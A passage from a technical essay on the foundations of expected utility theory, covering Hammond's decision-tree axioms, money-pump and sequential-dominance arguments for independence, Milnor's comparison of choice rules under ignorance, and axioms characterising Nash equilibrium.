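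Conversely, if an agent's ordering is complete and transitive and satisfies independence, the agent can accept, at each node, every move that keeps a top-ranked lottery within reach, and this rule satisfies all three axioms. Someone who rejects independence has to reject one of Hammond's axioms, but the theorem doesn't determine which one. The theorem is useful because it replaces a claim about mixtures with claims about how a person should act as events unfold, which may be easier to judge.

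Hammond's axioms allow ties, unlike the axiom of reflective stability. An agent who accepts every move at every node satisfies them, and so does one who accepts both of two lotteries with the same expected utility.

### Continuity and impossible branches

The three axioms alone don't imply that the agent maximises expected utility. Suppose she always minimises her chance of dying and, among equally safe options, maximises her chance of winning a prize. Her ordering is complete and transitive and satisfies independence, but no utility function represents it. She prefers the prize to no prize, and no prize to death. But she ranks any lottery between the prize and death below no prize, however likely the prize is, unless it is certain.

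Hammond excludes jumps of this kind by adding the condition that behaviour must vary continuously with the probabilities at chance nodes. An agent who also satisfies this condition maximises expected utility. Showing that a jump is a mistake is harder. Gustafsson points out that an agent whose behaviour jumps in this way would pay a fixed amount, say $10, to remove any risk of death, even one in a trillion. A trader could collect the $10 while almost certainly giving up nothing. Gustafsson considers this almost a money pump. It falls short of being one because the agent does get something she wants for her $10.

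The first axiom excludes chance branches with zero probability. Hammond notes that if trees could include them, every lottery would have to be as good as every other. Suppose a zero-probability branch leads to a choice between A and B, and the agent gets nothing otherwise. The overall lottery then gives her nothing for sure, whichever she would choose. If every move that leads to an acceptable lottery is itself acceptable, she may choose either. By separability, she may also choose either when offered A and B alone, and the same holds for any other pair. The axioms listed above don't imply that every such move is acceptable, because they restrict only the resulting lotteries. An expected-utility maximiser who would insist on A even in the zero-probability branch satisfies them.

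Leaving out zero-probability branches matters little when one person is deciding alone, but it matters more in game theory, because testing an equilibrium means asking what the players would do after a departure that the equilibrium gives probability zero. Hammond instead gives these branches an infinitesimal probability ε, which is positive but so small that nε is less than 1 for every whole number n. The agent then compares lotteries by their ordinary probabilities first and uses the infinitesimal parts only to settle ties. She still maximises expected utility, calculated in a number system that contains ε, provided we add an axiom that secures this order of priority and assume continuity for trees with ordinary probabilities.

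### Prerationality

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, starts instead with an agent's comparisons between pairs of lotteries, which specify which of the two, if either, would be regrettable. These comparisons are prerational if they extend to larger sets of lotteries so that some rule for behaviour leads, from every node of every finite decision tree, to exactly the lotteries that aren't regrettable.

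Regret in this sense follows a mistake that the agent could have foreseen, so losing a gamble that was worth taking doesn't count. Hammond borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a man is buying a car for $2,134.56. He is tempted to order it with a radio for $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. But if he already had the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio.

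The common-ratio chooser regards B as regrettable when the alternative is A, and C as regrettable when the alternative is D. In the tree with the draw, taking A gives her C overall, and taking B gives her the regrettable lottery at that node. Either choice leaves her with a regrettable lottery, so her comparisons aren't prerational.

In general, Hammond proves that comparisons are prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive, satisfy independence, and satisfy a strict version of Savage's sure-thing principle. This principle applies to events whose probabilities the agent doesn't know, such as the result of a horse race. If two options have the same results unless a certain horse wins, the agent must rank them by what they give her if it wins. Since this holds for every event, she can't treat any possible event as negligible. She maximises expected utility with subjective probabilities,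 all above zero, if her comparisons are also continuous, her tastes don't depend on which event occurs, and each state of the world allows at least three outcomes that she ranks strictly.

Grilo quotes Hammond as saying that the 2022 paper advances on the original. The 1988 theorem already covered events with unknown probabilities. The new condition is an improvement because it assumes nothing about how the agent actually plans or acts. She may revise her plans as often as she likes, provided that some way of acting could satisfy her own comparisons.

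Calling lotteries "regrettable" doesn't strengthen the argument, however, because the term is defined to mean only that the choice rule leaves them out. The common-ratio chooser may say that she would regret taking B if the choice had come up by itself, but not after the draw, because she had planned to take it. Hammond's definition rules out this distinction, since it applies the same comparison at a node whatever came before. So she can resist prerationality by rejecting separability, just as she could resist the older theorem.

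### Results that need fewer assumptions

Hammond's proof uses every finite tree and every lottery. Later results require less and separate the assumptions more clearly. According to Sarin and Wakker's *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis*, Karni and Schmeidler (1991) proved in *Atemporal dynamic consistency and expected utility theory* that an agent who satisfies reduction, separability and dynamic consistency must maximise expected utility.

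The three conditions conflict for the common-ratio chooser when she faces the draw. Before the draw, reduction leads her to prefer the plan to take B, because that plan amounts to D. Dynamic consistency then requires her to carry out the plan, but separability requires her to choose as she would from A and B alone, which means taking A. She can keep any two of the conditions. McClennen and Machina give up separability, Segal gives up reduction, and an agent who expects to depart from her best plan gives up dynamic consistency.

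Sarin and Wakker's own result, published in 1994, doesn't require reduction or even known probabilities. They consider an ice-cream vendor whose profit depends on whether the weather is warm or cold and whether the crowd is big or small. An analyst could draw the tree with either the weather or the crowd first. Either way, she can evaluate it by folding back. She replaces each later chance node with its certainty equivalent, the sure sum that is exactly as good, and then uses these sums to evaluate the earlier node. The first assumption is folding back, which combines separability with dynamic consistency. The second is that swapping two consecutive chance nodes doesn't change the evaluation.

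The two can conflict. Suppose the vendor earns $100 if it is warm and the crowd is big, nothing if it is warm and the crowd is small, and $50 if it is cold. Warm and cold weather are equally likely, as are big and small crowds, and crowd size is independent of the weather. The vendor is cautious and values a 50–50 gamble between two sums at 60% of the lower sum plus 40% of the higher.

| Drawn first | Certainty equivalents of the later nodes | Value of the whole tree |
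|---|---|---|
| Weather | warm $40, cold $50 | $44 |
| Crowd | big $70, small $20 | $40 |

If someone offered her $42 for the day's profit, she would refuse after folding back the first tree and accept after folding back the second, even though both trees describe the same day.

The proof shows that only a special kind of preference avoids this. With the weather first, folding back requires that her comparisons of warm-weather profits don't depend on what she would earn in the cold. With the crowd first, her comparisons of big-crowd profits can't depend on what she would earn from a small crowd. The warm-weather cases and the big-crowd cases overlap in one case, a warm day with a big crowd. A theorem that William Gorman proved in 1968 then implies that her comparisons within any group of cases are independent of the rest, and that she ranks profits x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ in the four cases by a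 sum f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + f₄(x₄). This is independence for uncertain events. The proof also assumes that her preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that she always prefers more profit to less.

The sum isn't yet an expected utility, because the four functions could differ in ways that probabilities don't explain. When the events have known probabilities, Sarin and Wakker need only standard symmetry conditions to derive expected utility. Both trees are also essential, because folding back the first tree alone allows the vendor to use one formula for warm days, another for cold days and a third to combine them.

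The result means that anyone who keeps folding back but gives up reduction has to say that the order of two chance events matters even when she makes no decision between them. Sarin and Wakker accept that the order of presentation may affect people in experiments, but consider it irrelevant to a decision analysis because the analyst chooses arbitrarily which event to draw first.

### Sequential dominance

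Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, first argues that the draw forces someone who violates these axioms to act against her own preferences. His main premise is that, at any node she can reach, a rational agent doesn't follow a plan if she prefers the prospect of another plan available there. Before the draw, the common-ratio chooser prefers the prospect of taking B, so following the plan to take A violates the premise. After a successful draw she prefers A, so taking B violates it too.

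The second and final premise is that preferences are irrational if they force such a violation in any possible situation, even if she never faces the draw. Most of the dispute is over the first premise, because it gives her preferences the same authority before and after the draw. Someone who thinks she should keep to her plan rejects what the premise implies after the draw. Someone who expects to take A can reject what it implies before the draw, on the grounds that the plan to take B isn't open to her. But Gustafsson counts a plan as available if the agent could intentionally follow it, whether or not she will.

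This argument covers only preferences that reverse when both lotteries are mixed with a third. An agent could instead prefer p to q but be indifferent between their mixtures with r. Gustafsson gives an example of a theory that allows this. Outcomes are good, neutral or cancelling, and a lottery's value is the chance of a good outcome minus the chance of a cancelling one, or zero if that difference is negative. A sure good outcome is therefore better than a sure neutral one, but if each is mixed evenly with a cancelling outcome, both mixtures have a value of zero. The theory differs from expected utility theory even though it satisfies completeness, transitivity and continuity, and mixing never reverses a preference under it.

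To rule out such cases, Gustafsson makes every outcome in p worse, but only slightly, so that the agent still prefers the worsened p to q. Mixing the worsened p with r gives something worse than the mixture of p and r and so, by transitivity, worse than the mixture of q and r. Her preference now reverses when r is mixed in, so the first argument applies. This extension assumes completeness and transitivity, which Hammond's theorem derives, and also that making one part of a mixture worse makes the whole worse.

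Gustafsson also argues against the pair of choices with which Allais challenged expected utility in 1953. Many people prefer $1 million for sure to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose someone with these preferences would pay $20 to get the option she prefers in each pair, and a fair coin decides which pair she faces. If she pays whichever way the coin lands, she has a 45% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 5% chance of $5 million, minus $20 in every case. The opposite choices would have given her the same chances without paying.

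AlexMennen's example had the same flaw. Gustafsson's version makes the charge more precise because it relies on the principle that one lottery is worse than another if each of its outcomes is worse than an equally likely outcome of the other. Lara Buchak, who defends the Allais choices, accepts an even stronger principle, so she would have to reject the way the argument applies preferences at different nodes.

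### A money pump for independence

The agent in the draw acts against a preference, but nobody takes her money. In his book on money pumps, Gustafsson adds a first choice that makes her pay. Suppose the common-ratio chooser would give up $10 from every outcome of D and still prefer it to C. She starts with D, in the form of a 25% chance of receiving B, and knows in advance everything that could follow:

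1. A trader offers to settle the matter for $10. If she pays, she keeps her chance of B, less $10 in every case, and makes no further choices.
2. If she refuses, the draw takes place, and three times in four she gets nothing.
3. If the draw succeeds, the trader offers to swap B for A at no charge.

The table shows what each plan gives her.

| Plan | Draw fails (75%) | Draw succeeds and B would win (20%) | Draw succeeds and B would lose (5%) |
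|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at the start | −$10 | $3,990 | −$10 |
| Refuse, then keep B | $0 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Refuse, then swap for A | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

She knows that after a successful draw she would swap B for A, because she prefers A. Refusing the first offer would therefore give her C. She prefers D minus $10 to C, so she pays. Yet if she had refused both offers, she would have kept D for free and been $10 better off however the draw and the lottery turned out.

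The Allais choices lead to a similar pump. Before the coin toss, the trader offers to fix the two lotteries she likes less, one for each side of the coin, for $10. She foresees that if she refuses, she will pay $20 for a swap whichever way the coin lands, and end up with the same chances as if she had accepted. So she pays $10 to avoid paying $20, though she could have refused every offer and paid nothing.

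These pumps work because the agent looks ahead. An agent with cyclic preferences who foresaw a trader's whole series of swaps could refuse to start. Gustafsson accepts that being exploited by someone who knows more than you needn't be a sign of irrationality, so he gives the agent full knowledge of the tree. She reasons by backward induction, predicting her last choice and treating it as fixed when she makes the earlier one. An agent who didn't do this might refuse the first offer, intending to keep B, and then swap for A after all. She would lose no money to the trader, but she would end up with C, which she ranks below D minus $10.

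Backward induction is controversial in long trees, where it can require an agent to trust her future rationality even after she has acted irrationally. Gustafsson's argument requires only a limited form. If refusing the first offer were rational, the agent could reach the swap without having made a mistake, so she could expect to choose rationally there and take A. Refusing would then give her C, which is worse than paying, so refusing is not rational.

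The other assumptions are that she would pay some positive amount to get D instead of C, that a rational agent never knowingly pays for what she could have kept for free, and separability. She takes A at the last node only because separability requires her to choose as she would if the choice between A and B had come up alone. If her earlier decision to keep B could give her a reason to keep it now, she would refuse both offers and pay nothing.

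## The case from uncertainty about which problem one faces

The arguments from decision trees depend on what an agent does after a chance event. An older argument concerns an agent who must act before she learns which of two problems she faces. If she would pick the same action in both, she should also pick it when a coin toss determines which one she faces.

An early version is the independence axiom. Gustafsson traces its "exactly when" form to Herman Rubin's 1949 working paper. Paul Samuelson's 1952 version uses two pairs of lotteries. If p is at least as good as q, and r is at least as good as s, then a coin toss between p and r is at least as good as a coin toss between q and s. This follows from applying independence twice, first to replace p with q and then to replace r with s.

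The sure-thing principle, which Hammond's theorem on prerationality uses, extends the idea to unknown probabilities. Leonard Savage published it in 1954 with the example of a businessman deciding whether to buy a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he should buy without knowing who will win. Formally, the principle is the requirement from the earlier horse-race example that results shared by two actions must not affect how the agent ranks them.

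### An action that only sometimes matters

Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957) describes a decision problem as a table with a row for each action and a column for each state of the world. The entries are utilities, so the agent averages them when she knows the probabilities of the states. Here she doesn't know the probabilities, and the question is whether consistency forces her to average the utilities anyway.

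Rubin's axiom covers the case where she must act without knowing whether she faces a problem of this kind or a trivial one, in which the payoff depends on the state but not on what she does. Her best actions should then be the same as in the first problem alone, since her choice makes no difference in the trivial one.

A rule associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, which picks the action whose worst payoff is highest, violates this axiom. In the table, each pair of numbers gives the payoffs in state 1 and state 2.

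| Action | First problem | Second problem | Fair coin between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 6 | 8, 0 | 4, 3 |
| b | 2, 3 | 8, 0 | 5, 1.5 |

In the first problem the rule picks b, because b yields at least 2 and a may yield nothing. In the second problem the actions are equally good. But when a coin decides between the problems, the rule picks a, because a averages at least 3 and b may average only 1.5. Randomising doesn't help, because giving any probability to the action the rule rejects lowers the worst payoff in the first problem and the worst average payoff under the coin toss.

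The rule's choice changes because the second problem gives the agent 8 units in state 1. Once she has a half chance of those 8 units, state 2 becomes the one to guard against, and a does better there. But she gets the 8 units whichever action she takes. If she chooses a and then learns that she is in the first problem, she will wish she had chosen b.

Luce and Raiffa note that Rubin's axiom also implies that adding a constant to every payoff in one state leaves the best actions unchanged. Take any problem P, and let P + c be the same problem with a constant added in each state. A fair coin between P and a problem that pays those constants whatever she does averages to half of P + c. So does a fair coin between P + c and a problem that always pays zero. By Rubin's axiom, the best actions in this average are those of P and also those of P + c, so the two problems have the same best actions.

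### Milnor's comparison of four rules

The mathematician John Milnor used axioms of this kind to compare rules for choosing without probabilities. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, began the study, and Luce and Raiffa present the version published in 1954. It covers four rules:

- Laplace's rule treats all states as equally probable and picks the action with the highest average payoff.
- Wald's rule picks the action with the highest worst payoff.
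- Hurwicz's rule fixes a number α between 0 and 1 and scores each action by α times its worst payoff plus 1−α times its best.
- Savage's rule looks at regret, the gap between what an action pays in a state and the most that any available action would pay there. It picks the action whose largest regret is smallest.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that Wald's rule and Savage's, which people sometimes confuse, agree only in special cases. In the first problem above, the largest regret is 2 for a and 3 for b, so Savage's rule picks a.

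Milnor's axioms concern a ranking of all the actions. All four rules satisfy six of the axioms. The ranking is complete and transitive, it doesn't depend on how we label actions or states, and it places an action above any other that pays less in every state. It is continuous in the payoffs, and it doesn't change if we choose a different zero or unit of utility or add an action that another one dominates. The other four axioms separate the rules:

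| Axiom | Laplace | Wald | Hurwicz | Savage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row adjunction: adding an action doesn't change the ranking of the others | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Column linearity: adding a constant to every payoff in one state doesn't change the ranking | yes | no | no | yes |
| Column duplication: adding a copy of a state doesn't change the ranking | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Convexity: tossing a coin between two equally good actions is no worse than either | yes | yes | no | yes |

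Wald's and Hurwicz's rules violate column linearity, the consequence of Rubin's axiom derived above, but Savage's rule satisfies it. The coin-toss argument therefore counts against Wald and Hurwicz but not against Savage. Savage's rule does fail row adjunction. Luce and Raiffa give an example of three actions with payoffs (10, 5, 1), (0, 10, 4) and (5, 2, 10) across three states. If only the last two actions are available, the rule picks the second. If the first is available too, it picks the third.

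Savage's rule also violates the broader principle that an action chosen in two problems should be chosen when a coin decides between them. Rubin's axiom covers only cases in which one of the problems is trivial. Suppose a pays (3, 0, 0) and b pays (0, 2, 2) in one problem, while a pays (0, 3, 0) and b pays (2, 0, 2) in another. In each problem the largest regret is 2 for a and 3 for b, so the rule picks a. If a fair coin decides between the problems, the average payoffs are (1.5, 1.5, 0) for a and (1, 1, 2) for b. The largest regret is then 2 for a and 0.5 for b, so the rule picks b. If the agent can randomise, the rule chooses a with probability 60% in each problem but 20% in the average.

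### How the axioms produce probabilities

Laplace's rule is the only one that satisfies column linearity and row adjunction, given a complete and transitive ranking that ignores labels and respects dominance. We can see why from the first problem, in which a pays (0, 6) and b pays (2, 3). Row adjunction means that adding a third action c, which pays (2.5, 3.5), doesn't affect how a compares with b.

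1. Subtract 3.5 from every payoff in state 2. Column linearity allows this, and a now pays (0, 2.5) compared with (2.5, 0) for c.
2. Swapping the names of the two actions and of the two states gives the same table. Labels don't matter, so a and c must tie.
3. Since c pays more than b in both states, it ranks above b. By transitivity, so does a.

The same steps work for any number of states. Moving some payoff from one state to another never changes an action's rank, so actions with the same total payoff rank equally, and an action with a higher total ranks higher. The agent acts as if every state were equally probable, although none of the axioms involves probability.

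The equal probabilities come from ignoring the labels of states. The statistician Herman Chernoff, also writing in 1954, used axioms about which actions are best instead of a complete ranking. Luce and Raiffa mainly follow his approach. Their theorem combines Rubin's axiom with the following conditions:

- Every problem has at least one best action, and the labels of actions don't matter.
- An action that matches or dominates a best action is itself best, and a dominated action never is.
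- Adding actions can't make an inferior action best, and can make a best action inferior only if one of the new actions is best.
- Randomising between two best actions is also best.

For any rule that satisfies these axioms, there are fixed probabilities for the states such that every best action maximises expected utility. The rule may still reject some actions that tie for the highest expected utility. If the labels of states don't matter either, the probabilities must be equal, and every action with the highest average utility is best. Rubin seems to have had a similar aim. Suppes, in *Some Open Problems in the Foundations of Subjective Probability*, mentions an unpublished paper in which Rubin sought to derive a probability distribution over states of the world.

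### Is the shared payoff really irrelevant?

Luce and Raiffa consider a mild pessimist, who gives somewhat more weight to whichever state looks worse. If action a pays (0, −9) in states 1 and 2 and b pays (−10, 0), state 1 looks slightly worse, so she picks a. Suppose instead that a fair coin toss determines whether she faces this problem or one that pays (1000, 0) whatever she does. The average payoffs of a and b are then (500, −4.5) and (495, 0). State 2 looks much worse, so she may pick b.

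They reply that the same reasoning would favour (100, 0) over (500, −0.01), which seems wrong. But this reply works only against someone who gives almost all the weight to the worse state. A person who gives it a weight of 60% switches from a to b in their main example, yet still chooses (500, −0.01) over (100, 0). A better reply to her is the original reason for the axiom, that she would get the 1000 whichever action she took. She can answer that the 1000 affects how badly off she would be in each state, and so which state she most needs to guard against.

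A different objection is that Rubin's axiom forces an agent who knows nothing about the states to act as if she knew something. Suppose one action pays (6, 2, 2, 2) and another pays (0, 5, 5, 5). Under Laplace's rule she chooses the second, which averages 3.75 compared with 3. Each action pays the same amount in all of the last three states. If we merge those states into one, the payoffs become (6, 2) and (0, 5), and she chooses the first. According to the objection, someone who is completely ignorant has no reason to consider the merged state three times as likely as the other.

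Replacing Rubin's axiom with column duplication gives a very different theory. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proved that under such axioms only the worst and best payoffs of each action matter. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) considers this a strong argument for Hurwicz's rule. But suppose there are a hundred states, and one action pays 0 in the first and 1 in the other ninety-nine, while another pays 1 in the first and 0 in the others. Strangely, Hurwicz's rule ranks the two actions equally. A defender can say that preferring the first action assumes that the ninety-nine states are together more likely than the one, which a completely ignorant agent can't assume. This defense is consistent, but it makes the rule hard to apply outside complete ignorance, and few decision-makers are completely ignorant.

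### Varying the beliefs instead of the payoffs

So far the payoffs have varied from problem to problem. Gilboa and Schmeidler (2001), in *A Derivation of Expected Utility Maximization in the Context of a Game*, published in a journal in 2003, keep the actions fixed and vary the agent's beliefs. For each probability distribution over a finite set of states, she ranks her actions. The theorem doesn't start with any utilities. It has four conditions:

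- Order: under each belief, the ranking is complete and transitive.
- Combination: if a is at least as good as b under belief p and under belief q, the same holds under every mixture of p and q. If a is strictly better under p or q, it is strictly better under every mixture that gives both some weight.
- Continuity: if a is strictly better than b under p, it remains so under a mixture of p and any other belief, provided p gets enough weight.
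- Diversity: for any four actions and any order of them, she strictly ranks them in that order under some belief. If she has fewer than four actions, this applies to all of them.

The combination condition is a version of the coin-toss argument. Suppose two urns contain different known proportions of red and black balls. If an agent would choose option *a* for a draw from either urn, she should also choose it when a coin toss decides which urn to draw from. The coin toss changes only the probability of drawing red.

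An agent satisfies all four conditions exactly when a sufficiently varied matrix of numbers u(a, s), one for each action and state, represents her rankings. Under a belief that assigns probability p(s) to each state, a is at least as good as b exactly when

Σ p(s)u(a, s) ≥ Σ p(s)u(b, s).

With four or more actions, "sufficiently varied" means that no row of the matrix is at or below a weighted combination of three other rows in every state, where the weights sum to 1 but may be negative. The only changes to the matrix that preserve the rankings are multiplying all of it by a positive number and adding a constant to every entry in a column. Milnor assumed column linearity as an axiom, but here it follows from the theorem.

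The proof begins with two actions, a and b. By the combination condition, the beliefs that favour each action form a convex set. As in the proof about appointing successors, a flat boundary separates the two sets. With the payoffs of the first problem above, this boundary is at a 60% probability of state 1, with a better below it and b better above. Each boundary determines the difference in utility between the two actions in every state, up to a common scale. Transitivity makes the boundaries for any three actions a, b and c consistent, so that the utility difference between a and c is the sum of the differences between a and b and between b and c. Diversity ensures that a single scale works for all the actions.

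Gilboa and Schmeidler emphasise that the matrix includes every psychological or social effect of getting an outcome in this particular game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Someone who refuses $1 out of $10 may still maximise expected utility, because the matrix can have a low number for accepting an insulting offer. For the same reason, we can't infer the matrix from her choices between ordinary gambles.

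Rubin's reason for ruling out the worst-payoff rule is also absent from the theorem. A person who always follows the rule ranks b above a in the first problem, whatever her beliefs. Her rankings satisfy order, combination and continuity, and violate only diversity. A matrix that gives each action its worst payoff in every state even represents them. The theorem holds the payoffs fixed, and her inconsistency appears only when they change.

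### When the probabilities of the scenarios are unknown

All these arguments assume that the agent knows the chance of facing each problem. If a single action is best in both, she doesn't need to know this chance, because the coin-toss condition applies whatever the coin's bias. The difficulty arises when she thinks several probabilities are possible and judges each plan by the probability that is worst for it.

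*A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (Aryal and Stauber, 2014) gives an example in which a player must choose between M and N without seeing whether her opponent has played L or R. The opponent can also end the game before she chooses.

| Opponent's move | Payoff from M | Payoff from N |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 101 |
| R | 101 | 100 |
| Ends the game | −1 | −1 |

Suppose she is sure that R has a probability of at least 90%, but has no view about how the remaining probability is divided. Before the game, the worst case for either plan is a 10% chance that the opponent ends the game, which makes M worth 90.8 and N worth 89.9, so she plans to play M. If the game continues, the worst case for M is a 10% chance of L, which makes M worth 90.9, whereas N guarantees 100. She therefore abandons her plan and plays N or, if she can randomise, plays N with probability 101/102.

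Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 how to avoid this. The set of beliefs must contain every pairing of a possible probability that the game ends and a possible probability of L if it continues. The player must then consider the belief that the game has a 10% chance of ending and, if it continues, a 10% chance of L. That makes M worth only 81.71 at the start, so she plans to play N and does so. But this belief gives R an overall probability of 81%, and she was sure it was at least 90%, so she becomes consistent only by considering a belief she had ruled out. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) argues that agents should use worst-case choice after seeing the data only when doing so doesn't introduce beliefs outside their original set.

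Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, study the same problem for statistical rules that specify in advance a response to each possible result. A drug regulator might publish the conditions for approval and then reject a drug that meets them, because the rule no longer looks sensible once the data are in. For rules that minimise the worst loss or the worst regret, there is often a "least favorable" prior, a probability distribution over the states under which the rule is optimal. Lim and Park prove that the rule's response is also optimal under this distribution after it is updated on the data. But the distribution depends on the decision problem and the rules available, so it need not match the regulator's beliefs.

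One proposed criterion uses probabilities at one stage only. The agent assigns a probability to each possible result, finds the worst expected payoff of her planned action given that result, and averages these worst cases, weighted by those probabilities. Its proponents argue that probabilities are needed only for the results, which are often easier to judge. An economist evaluating a cash-transfer programme may not know how to assign probabilities to every possible pattern of effects, but may know from earlier studies what results to expect.

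We can apply this to the earlier coin toss by treating the problem she faces as the result. The worst payoff for b is 2 in the first problem and 0 in the second, which averages to 1. For a, both worst payoffs are 0. The criterion therefore picks b, as in the first problem alone, and the reversal disappears. However, the worst case for b is state 1 in the first problem and state 2 in the second, so she has to act as if the coin could influence the state. She must also distinguish a coin toss between two problems from a single problem with the averaged payoffs, where she would still pick a. *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (Brandl and Brandt, 2023) explicitly treats the two as equivalent, and Rubin's axiom counts against Wald's rule only if they are equivalent.

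Lim and Park's criterion still requires a probability for each problem. These probabilities often don't matter if the decision maker can wait to see which problem she faces, because the action with the best worst case in that problem is then best whatever the probabilities. They do matter if she must commit to an action beforehand. Suppose b has the better worst case by 2 units in one problem, and a has the better worst case by 1 unit in another. She should choose b if the probability of the first problem is above one third, and a if it is below. If she knows only that this probability is between 20% and 50%, the criterion doesn't determine which she should choose.

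## The same case for randomised actions

Most of the coin-toss arguments so far concern agents who rank their actions or pick the best ones. Brandl and Brandt apply the same idea to agents who may randomise over their actions. They prove that any behaviour satisfying three axioms, none of which refers to maximisation, maximises expected payoff. Their theorem covers games with any number of players, but the core of the argument works even for one agent with two actions.

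### Three axioms for randomised choice

For a single agent, a problem G lists a number, the payoff, for each action. In a game, each player's payoff depends on everyone's actions. A rule f assigns to each problem a set f(G) of acceptable probability distributions over the actions or, in a game, of acceptable strategy profiles, which specify one distribution for each player. The axioms are:

- Clone invariance: two actions of a player are clones if they always give everyone the same payoffs. The player may divide probability among clones in any way, and adding or deleting a clone changes nothing else.
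- Scenario consistency: what the rule accepts in each of two problems with the same actions, it also accepts when chance decides which of them the agent faces. In symbols, f(G) ∩ f(G′) ⊆ f(λG + (1−λ)G′) for every λ from 0 to 1.
- Dominance: if one action pays strictly more than each of the player's other actions, whatever the other players do, then every acceptable distribution gives it some probability.

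In the problem λG + (1−λ)G′, each payoff is the weighted average of the corresponding payoffs in G and G′. Treating a coin toss between two problems as this single averaged problem is an assumption, and arguably one that already contains part of expected utility theory.

Clone invariance requires the rule to return a set. If the rule allows putting all the probability on one of two clones, it must also allow every other split between them. Clone invariance also implies that labels don't matter, since renaming an action amounts to adding a clone under the new name and deleting the original.

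The dominance axiom is very weak. It allows an agent to put 99% of the probability on an action that has a lower payoff than another in every case.

### One agent, two actions

Suppose action a pays 1, action b pays 0, and the rule accepts a probability of one half on each.

1. Add a clone of a, named a′, and move all of a's probability to it. Clone invariance allows this.
2. Swap the labels of a′ and b. Each has a probability of one half, so the rule accepts the same distribution in the relabelled problem.
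3. Let a fair coin decide between the problems before and after the swap. By scenario consistency, the rule still accepts the same distribution.

| | a | a′ | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff before the swap | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Payoff after the swap | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average payoff | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Probability throughout | 0 | ½ | ½ |

In the averaged problem, *a* has a higher payoff than either alternative but is chosen with probability zero. This violates dominance, so the rule can't have accepted the even split.

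The same argument rules out giving b any positive probability. We can split a's probability equally among enough clones that none is more likely than b, and then split off from b a clone as likely as each clone of a. Averaging over every labelling of these equally likely actions gives each of them a payoff below 1, while the original a still has a payoff of 1 but zero probability. For example, if b has a probability of 10%, nine clones of a get 10% each, and after averaging all ten actions have a payoff of 0.9.

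With more actions, this procedure excludes every action that has a lower payoff than the best. Actions with equal payoffs are clones when there is only one agent, so she may divide her probability among the best ones in any way. So if the rule accepts at least one distribution in every problem, it accepts exactly those that put all the probability on actions with the highest payoff.

This differs from the theorem about appointing successors, in which a stable agent must always break ties in the same direction. There, two lotteries with the same expected utility are still different, so an axiom can require the agent to keep choosing the same one. Here the payoffs are numbers from the start, so two actions with the same number are clones, and the agent must be free to take either.

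Even for one agent, all three axioms are necessary, because for each axiom there is a rule that violates only that one. The uniformly random rule violates only clone invariance, and a rule that accepts everything violates only dominance. A rule that accepts any distribution giving the best actions some probability violates only scenario consistency. Suppose three actions have payoffs (3, 0, 2) in one problem and (0, 3, 2) in another. This rule accepts an even split between the first two actions in both problems. But the average payoffs are (1.5, 1.5, 2), so the third action is best on average, and the rule rejects the split because it gives that action no probability.

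### When randomising is a hedge

In these problems the agent knows each action's payoff, so randomising never does better than taking the best action. Randomising can help when payoffs depend on an unknown state. For example, one action might yield 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and another the reverse. Either action alone could yield 0, but choosing between them with a fair coin toss gives an expected payoff of ½ in both states.

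Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016), in *Mixed extensions of decision problems under uncertainty*, let an agent choose a randomised action, as if she handed the decision to a random device. They assume she is indifferent between two randomised actions whenever both give each outcome the same probability in every state. This assumption goes further than clone invariance, which only compares single actions.

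The main example is Daniel Ellsberg's. An urn contains 100 balls, all black or white, in an unknown proportion. Many people are indifferent between betting $100 on white and betting it on black, but would rather bet on a fair coin. Howard Raiffa proposed that such a person toss the coin, then bet on white if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. Whichever ball comes out, she has a 50% chance of winning, just as if she had bet on the coin. By the assumption about randomised actions, she should like this gamble as much as the coin bet, and so prefer it to either bet on the urn.

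But independence, applied to randomised actions, implies that if she is indifferent between the two bets on the urn, she is also indifferent between either bet and an even mixture of the two. Her preferences therefore violate independence. Battigalli and colleagues consider independence a strong requirement here because it rules out hedging. They require it only for lotteries whose chances are the same in every state, where there is nothing to hedge. Extending it to all randomised actions leads to expected utility with subjective probabilities. If they instead assume extreme caution, meaning that she prefers a lottery with the same chances in every state to any randomised action that is worse in at least one state, they get Wald's worst-case rule.

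One could also object to treating Raiffa's gamble and the coin bet as equivalent. Once the coin has landed, the coin bet is settled whatever the colour of the ball, while Raiffa's gamble still wins with one colour and loses with the other. Someone who cares how her results in different states are connected may prefer one bet to the other, although the chances of winning are the same.

The value of the hedge also depends on commitment to the result of the toss. If the coin lands heads before she draws a ball, she is left with a bet on white, which she likes less than a coin toss, and she would toss again if she could. Battigalli and colleagues assume that she can't change the action the device selects, so for them it makes no difference whether the toss comes before or after the draw.

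### From one agent to several players

In a game, each player is uncertain about what the others will do. A strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player could raise their expected payoff by changing only their own distribution. Brandl and Brandt prove that if a rule satisfies the three axioms and accepts at least one profile in every game, it accepts exactly the Nash equilibria.

Surprisingly, players end up comparing expected payoffs even though the dominance axiom compares actions only case by case. A small game shows how this happens. The first player chooses T or B, and the second, whose payoff is always zero, chooses L or R with equal probability. The table shows the first player's payoffs.

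| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 4 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |

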